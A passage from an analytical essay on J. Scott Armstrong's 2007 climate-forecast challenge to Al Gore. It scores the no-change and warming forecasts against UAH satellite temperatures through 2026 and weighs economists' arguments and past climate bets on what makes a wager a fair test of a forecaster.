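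Daily Kos' *Al Gore would have WON global warming bet math says*, a post by one of the site's users, proposed a different correction. The user argued that the warming line should pass through the average of the observations at the middle of the decade, so that the comparison would test only its slope. In the annual data, this cuts the warming line's total error from 1.66°C to 1.08°C, far below the error of the no-change forecast. This is good evidence that a slope of 3°C per century described the decade reasonably well. But it isn't a fair way to score a forecast, because nobody in 2007 could have known the average temperature of the next ten years.

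### The extension to 2027

In the same article, according to HotWhopper, Green announced that theclimatebet.com would follow the contest for another ten years. Armstrong had offered to extend it while keeping the 2007 average as the starting value, arguing that a longer period gives a better test of climate forecasts. The offer was risky because the warming line would be 0.60°C above the 2007 average by 2027, and the no-change forecast would win only if temperatures stayed, on the whole, less than halfway from that average to the line.

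On annual values, the warming forecast took the lead within three years. Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, reported that it was ahead by that measure and close to overtaking on monthly values. He also noted that Armstrong's commentary had stopped in July 2020. UAH's annual means support his result on annual values. The no-change forecast still led at the end of 2019, by 1.86 to 2.00 (lower is better), but trailed a year later, by 2.20 to 2.05.

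Schmidt called the score noisy and said it behaves rather like a random walk over short periods, and the next year's results fit that description. La Niña returned in 2021, temperatures fell, and the totals at the end of that year were nearly level, at 2.32 for the no-change forecast and 2.35 for the warming line. On annual values, the warming line would have won a 13-year contest, and a 14-year contest would have been too close to call. On Armstrong's monthly scoring, the no-change forecast was still slightly ahead after 13 years.

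Then temperatures rose sharply. In *2024 Sets New Record for Warmest Year In Satellite Era* (2025), Roy Spencer, who helps produce the UAH record, reports annual means of +0.43°C for 2023 and +0.77°C for 2024. The 2024 figure was far above the 2007 level and 0.24°C above the warming line. UAH's *Global Temperature Report* (2026) gives +0.47°C for 2025, the second warmest year in the record, even though there was no major El Niño. Armstrong died in 2023, before most of this happened.

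Adding 2023, 2024 and 2025 to the earlier totals gives 3.93°C for no change and 2.75°C for the warming line. This calculation, again from UAH's figures, leaves out 2022 and combines two versions of the record, because UAH moved from version 6.0 to 6.1 after it dropped an ageing satellite's data from 2021 onwards. Both versions measure anomalies from the same 1991–2020 average. Including 2022 could narrow the gap by at most 0.45°C, and only if the whole year had been as cold as 2007 or colder. Spencer's monthly values for the first half of that year average about +0.11°C, so the true effect was probably smaller. The warming line was therefore ahead by at least 0.73°C at the end of 2025.

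Monthly temperatures in 2026 have also favoured the warming forecast. The midpoint for the year is +0.305°C, and every month from January to May was above it, ranging from +0.35°C to +0.53°C (Spencer, 2026, *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026*). Later figures come from reposts on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for September, 2026* (2026) gives +0.68°C for August, and *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2026* (2026) gives +0.61°C for September and +0.69°C for October. All three months were above even the warming line, at +0.59°C.

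The warming line now also wins under monthly scoring. From 2023 to 2025, the no-change forecast's monthly errors exceeded the warming line's by about 12°C in total. Even if every month of 2021 and 2022 had been colder than 2007, the no-change forecast could have gained at most about 10.4°C on the warming line in those two years, and it was only slightly ahead when Schmidt checked.

One year of the contest remains, and it can hardly change the result. The no-change forecast could gain at most 0.60°C on the annual score in 2027, which is less than the smallest lead the warming line could have had at the end of 2025. It would gain that much only if 2027 were no warmer than 2007. Rohde (2026), in *October 2026 Temperature Update*, describes an El Niño at record strength and expects 2026 to be the warmest year in the surface record, so 2027 is likely to begin very warm.

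## What a wager needs to hold a forecaster to account

The no-change forecast won over ten years and will almost certainly lose over twenty, but Gore didn't agree to either contest and neither result cost anyone money. Several economists have argued that public bets can hold forecasters to account by making them pay for confident predictions that turn out wrong. Their arguments, and the climate bets that people have accepted, provide a standard for judging Armstrong's challenge.

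### The case for betting

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) argued that academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right. He thought this did the most damage when a scientific question mattered for public policy, and gave the greenhouse effect as one example. He proposed a betting market on scientific questions, whose odds would give a running measure of informed opinion.

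Hanson found a precedent for a well-designed bet from about 1651, when chemical physicians, whom the British medical schools excluded, challenged the established doctors. The two sides would divide several hundred poor people with fevers and other illnesses by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins beforehand.

Alex Tabarrok, another economist, gave the idea its slogan in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a Marginal Revolution blog post. The public editor of the New York Times had criticized the election forecaster Nate Silver for offering to bet on his forecast. Tabarrok thought the Times should require such bets, because they cost more for people who don't believe what they say than for people who do. The Times would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, pick the side at random, and tell him which only after the election,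 so that the bet gave him no reason to favor either candidate. A Mother Jones columnist, in *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, thought this might work for someone like Silver, who gives numbers, but couldn't see how it would work for vaguer pundits. Gore's warning about tipping points raises the same difficulty.

James Annan, a climate scientist then working in Japan, applied the argument to climate in a 2005 guest post on RealClimate. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen had said the world was as likely to cool as to warm over the next 20 years, and that he would bet on it. When Annan approached him, Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1 in his favor. According to *Climate bets* (2018), a blog post, Annan would have paid $10,000 if temperatures fell and received $200 if they rose. Lindzen's side of that bet would be attractive to anyone who thought the chance of cooling was above about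 2%.

Annan's own rough estimate of the chance of cooling was 10%. He took the IPCC's projection as 0.3°C of warming over the 20 years, with an uncertainty of 0.1°C, and allowed a further uncertainty of 0.15°C for natural variability. If the two are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.18°C. Cooling would require a result 1.7 standard deviations below the projection, which has a chance of about 5%. He added another 5% for a large volcanic eruption. At 10%, Annan would have lost $820 on average under Lindzen's terms. He concluded that Lindzen was in practice no more doubtful about warming than the IPCC.

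That goes a little too far. Someone who puts the chance of cooling at exactly 50% gains nothing on average from an even bet, so he should hold out for better odds. People also often open a negotiation by asking for more than they would accept. But 50 to 1 is very far from even odds.

The odds that someone accepts are better evidence of their confidence. In 2011 Annan agreed to pay the climate economist Chris Hope £3,333 if 2015 was cooler than 2008, and to receive £666 if it was warmer. The bet, which Annan won, made sense only for someone at least 83% sure that 2015 would be warmer.

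### Objections

Hope's side of the same bet illustrates one weakness of the theory. Nuccitelli (2016) recounts in *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* that Hope had offered, at a conference of mostly sceptical people in Cambridge, to bet £1,000 that 2015 would be hotter. Two of them accepted. Once he had also bet against Annan, he stood to make about £1,333 whatever the temperature did. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argued more generally that a bet can offset some other risk and so reveal little about what the bettor believes. In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok accepted this but thought such cases unusual. He also argued that betting makes people state their claims more precisely, even when the stakes are small. Tyler Cowen, his co-blogger, compared small personal bets to supporting a sports team.

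A bet also settles only the claim written into it. Bryan Caplan had won a bet with Cowen about unemployment. On Econlib (2016), he conceded that broader questions about the labour market remained, but objected to changing the subject when a bet had made progress on a narrower one. In *What a Bet Shows*, on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that a single win is only slight evidence of better judgment. He put much more weight on a long record, such as his own 14 wins out of 14.

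Caplan was much harsher about people who never bet. He wrote in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that their refusal shows that "deep down" they know they don't know what they are talking about. The economist Scott Sumner gave other reasons for refusing on Econlib in 2024. He disliked the aggravation, expected one bet to bring demands for more, and could not be sure that a stranger would pay. He thought this last risk tilted any such bet against him, since he knew he would pay. Dourado added in *Some points on betting* that well-known people receive so many challenges that answering them must be exhausting. Hanson, though enthusiastic about betting, advised people to decline a stranger's bet on an odd subject even if it looks impossible to lose, because the stranger may know something about the wording. He had less sympathy for opinionated people who would not risk even $10 a year.

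Annan's own list of sceptics who had refused to bet shows how hard refusals are to interpret. It included Patrick Michaels, on the strength of a bet that the newsletter World Climate Report had offered in 1998 on the next ten years of satellite temperatures. Chip Knappenberger replied for the newsletter that Annan had asked to join more than five years later, at "halftime", while expecting the original terms. The list also included Galina Mashnich, a solar physicist in Irkutsk, who accepted a bet with Annan that same summer. (Another name was Piers Corbyn, whom Hanson had praised in 1990 for winning 80% of his weather bets against a bookmaker.)

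Together, these arguments suggest that both sides of a bet should agree to its terms, and that each should back a forecast it actually believes. A third party should hold the money, and someone with no stake should judge the result. The bettors should agree on the data and the scoring in advance, and choose a period long enough to distinguish the trend from the noise.

### Bets that people accepted

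Mashnich and her colleague Vladimir Bashkirtsev bet Annan $10,000 that the years 2012 to 2017 would be cooler on average than 1998 to 2003. Annan had already failed to agree terms with seven other people. The bettors chose the surface record of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Comparing six-year averages kept any one hot or cold year from deciding the result. *Climate bets* gives the averages as +0.30°C for the first period and +0.55°C for the second. Every year of the second period was warmer than every year of the first, except that 2012 was 0.01°C cooler than 1998. Annan won easily, but the Russians never paid and, according to Gavin Schmidt, did not even answer emails.

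Schmidt concluded that bets without escrow cannot separate sincere claims from insincere ones, because some people don't mind a reputation for not paying. Some losers do pay without escrow. In 1989 the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser bet James Hansen $100 that there would be no new temperature record within three years, and he paid in January 1991, after a record in 1990. But a reader who commented on Schmidt's post was still waiting for his winnings from a couple of $100 temperature bets, whereas his $1,000 bet on the US presidency, for which a neutral party held both cheques, "paid off nicely".

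Annan lost his £100 bet with the astrophysicist David Whitehouse. BBC radio's *More or Less* arranged and judged the bet, so the judge was independent. Annan needed one of the years from 2008 to 2011 to be warmer than 1998 in HadCRUT3, the version of the Hadley Centre record then in use. The warmest, 2010, reached +0.48°C, against +0.55°C for 1998. Another commenter on Schmidt's post pointed out that a different temperature record would have reversed the result. Annan had also given himself only four chances to beat a year with an exceptionally strong El Niño. Still, the two men had agreed on a record beforehand, so the winner was clear.

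Rob Honeycutt and Dana Nuccitelli, who write for Skeptical Science, made a more robust bet with Pierre Gosselin, who runs the sceptical blog NoTricksZone, and some of his readers. If 2011–2020 was warmer than 2001–2010, Gosselin's side would donate what it had pledged to charity, and otherwise Honeycutt's side would (Honeycutt, 2021, *A Climate Bet Impossible to Lose*). They used the average of two satellite records, including UAH, because Honeycutt expected sceptics to trust them.

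Both satellite groups revised their methods during the decade. The revisions moved the data by about 0.05°C and changed which group's record was warmer, but the second decade was still clearly warmer than the first. In Armstrong's contest, by contrast, lowering the starting value by 0.04°C would have changed the winner. Honeycutt compared every pair of consecutive ten-year periods in the satellite data and found none in which the later one was cooler, so the choice of dates doesn't explain the result.

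Gosselin conceded and paid. Some of his readers also paid, but many did not, and nobody had collected the pledges in advance. The bet's robustness also made it less informative. Honeycutt had been nearly certain of winning from the start, and a bet on whether one decade will be warmer than the last does little to distinguish between forecasts of 0.1°C and 0.3°C of warming per decade.

RealClimate's contributors offered a bet on a more specific forecast to the people who had made it. Noel Keenlyside and colleagues had predicted in 2008 that global temperatures would cool slightly. Nuccitelli (2015), in *Betting against global warming is a sure way to lose money*, quotes the offer to bet €2,500 on each of two periods, with Keenlyside's group winning any tie. The bets would have used HadCRUT3, the temperature record in Keenlyside's paper. His group declined, and would have lost both bets.

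### How long a bet should run

Knappenberger gave Annan a useful estimate of how long such bets need to be. He put the year-to-year noise in global temperature at 0.085°C, and calculated that 20 years are enough to distinguish two trends only if they differ by at least about 0.15°C per decade. If each year's noise is independent, the uncertainty of a fitted trend shrinks with the length of the period raised to the power 1.5. Over ten years, the trends would therefore have to differ by

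$0.15 \times 2^{1.5} \approx 0.42$°C per decade.

Armstrong's two forecasts differed by 0.30°C per decade, and by this reckoning it would take 12 or 13 years to distinguish them. This is only a rough guide, because his contest compared forecast errors instead of fitted trends, and UAH temperatures are noisier than surface ones. But it suggests that ten years was somewhat too short.

Other bettors have designed their bets to reduce the problem. Brian Schmidt, a blogger, arranged for his 2007 bet with the sceptic David Evans to pay out after 10, 15 and 20 years. Two Swedes, one of them a sceptic, divided a 20-year bet into four parts and raised the stakes each time, because they expected the first part to be mostly noise. Each had won one part when the sceptic died and the remaining two parts lapsed. Caplan suggested in *Climate Bet Details* that a bet should be cancelled unless temperature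 moved by more than two standard deviations.

Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2015), in *Betting strategies on fluctuations in the transient response of greenhouse warming*, tested 15-year bets against the whole surface temperature record. For each year, they compared the average temperature of the next 15 years with that of the previous 15, and called it a draw if the two were within 0.02°C. Before 1970, bets on warming won in some years and bets on cooling won in others. From 1970 on, bets on warming won every time. They attributed the change to greenhouse gases, which by then were warming the surface by about 0.01°C a year, as fast as natural variation typically warms or cools it over a 15-year period.

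They then invented five bettors who each used a simple rule to predict the next 15-year average, and the closest prediction won each year's bet. A "persistence" bettor, who predicted that the last 15 years' average would continue, won the most bets, 43 of 120. A bettor who extended the recent trend won 30, and one who picked out the steepest recent warming won 28. But the persistence bettor had not won since 1970. In 109 climate model runs, the persistence strategy also rarely won between about 1970 and the late 21st century.

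Persistence is close to Armstrong's no-change forecast, so these results bear on his estimate of a nearly 70% chance of winning, which relied mostly on temperatures from before 1970. Bets made in consecutive years share 14 of their 15 outcome years, so the bets from 1970 to 2000 amount to only about three separate trials. Risbey and colleagues also tested persistence against forecasts based on recent temperatures, which would usually have been less steep than the warming line of 0.3°C per decade. Their results are a good reason to expect no change to lose to a sensible competing forecast, but they don't show that it should have lost to the steeper line.

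### Armstrong's offer

Armstrong did several things that most forecasters never do. He published a numerical forecast with a date on it, reported the score month by month, and gave himself a chance of about 30% of losing. Caplan wrote in 2007 that no climate sceptic had done more to put his money where his mouth was. (Mashnich and Bashkirtsev had a better claim at that point, since their opponent had accepted.)

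The offer that Armstrong faxed to Gore was also better, by most of these conditions, than the contest he went on to track.

| Condition | Offer of June 2007 | Contest tracked to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed terms | Gore could accept or decline | Armstrong set them alone |
| Own forecasts | Gore would choose a climate model | Armstrong assigned Gore the warming line |
| Money with a third party | $10,000 each in a charitable trust | No money |
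| Neutral judge | Independent panel to choose the stations | Armstrong's own website |
| Data and scoring fixed in advance | Average error at ten stations, not yet named | Absolute error on UAH, which came in later |
| Long enough period | Ten years | Ten years |

Armstrong kept the score, but this mattered less than it might have because UAH publishes its figures and anyone could check his sums. An opponent would have disputed the choice of forecast. In 2005, Annan had read the IPCC as projecting 0.15°C per decade, half the slope of the warming line. On UAH's annual figures, a line rising at that rate from the 2007 average has a total error of 1.40°C over the ten years, compared with 1.51°C for a forecast of no change. If someone like Annan had taken the bet and backed 0.15°C per decade, Armstrong would probably have lost narrowly.

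Caplan had asked whether Armstrong would bet with anyone other than Gore, since many believers in warming wanted someone to bet against. In the reply that Caplan published on Econlib, Armstrong at first discussed only the benefits of having Gore take part. When Caplan pressed him, he wrote: "We do have someone in mind, but there is some flexibility." Caplan said this had raised his hopes, but no other opponent appeared in the contest that Armstrong tracked.

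Gavin Schmidt fairly complained that Armstrong had ignored better-designed bets from Annan and Brian Schmidt. Annan had spent two years looking for sceptics to bet with, and either he or Brian Schmidt would have brought his own forecast and argued over the terms. If the aim was to test forecasts, it should not have mattered that Gore could bring Armstrong more publicity than either of them.

### What Gore's refusal shows

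Risbey and colleagues took the shortage of sceptics willing to bet as a sign that the sceptics' disagreement with the IPCC was largely "posturing". By the same reasoning, Gore's refusal to bet would suggest that he didn't believe his own warnings. The inference is weak in both cases, but weaker for Gore because he had given no temperature forecast and never negotiated odds, whereas Lindzen had stated a probability and then asked for terms that didn't match it.

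Gore also had good reason to dislike the terms. *Wharton Professor bets Al Gore on Global Warming II* (2007) reproduces comments by Annan, who called the use of raw model output at a handful of places a "trivial trick". Climate models of the time typically divided the world into boxes about 300 km across and could be consistently too warm or too cold in a given region. Forecasters routinely correct for this, but Armstrong's terms ruled out adjustments by hand. If a model was always 1°C too cold at some station, it would lose there to a forecast of last year's average almost regardless of how well it predicted the warming. Judging by his office's replies, though, Gore probably didn't consider this objection.

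Gore could have made a counter-offer without betting any money, for instance by defending the IPCC's figure of 0.2°C of warming per decade against a forecast of no change. He didn't, which is fair evidence that he did not want to defend a number in a contest with Armstrong, but we can infer very little from it about how much warming he expected.
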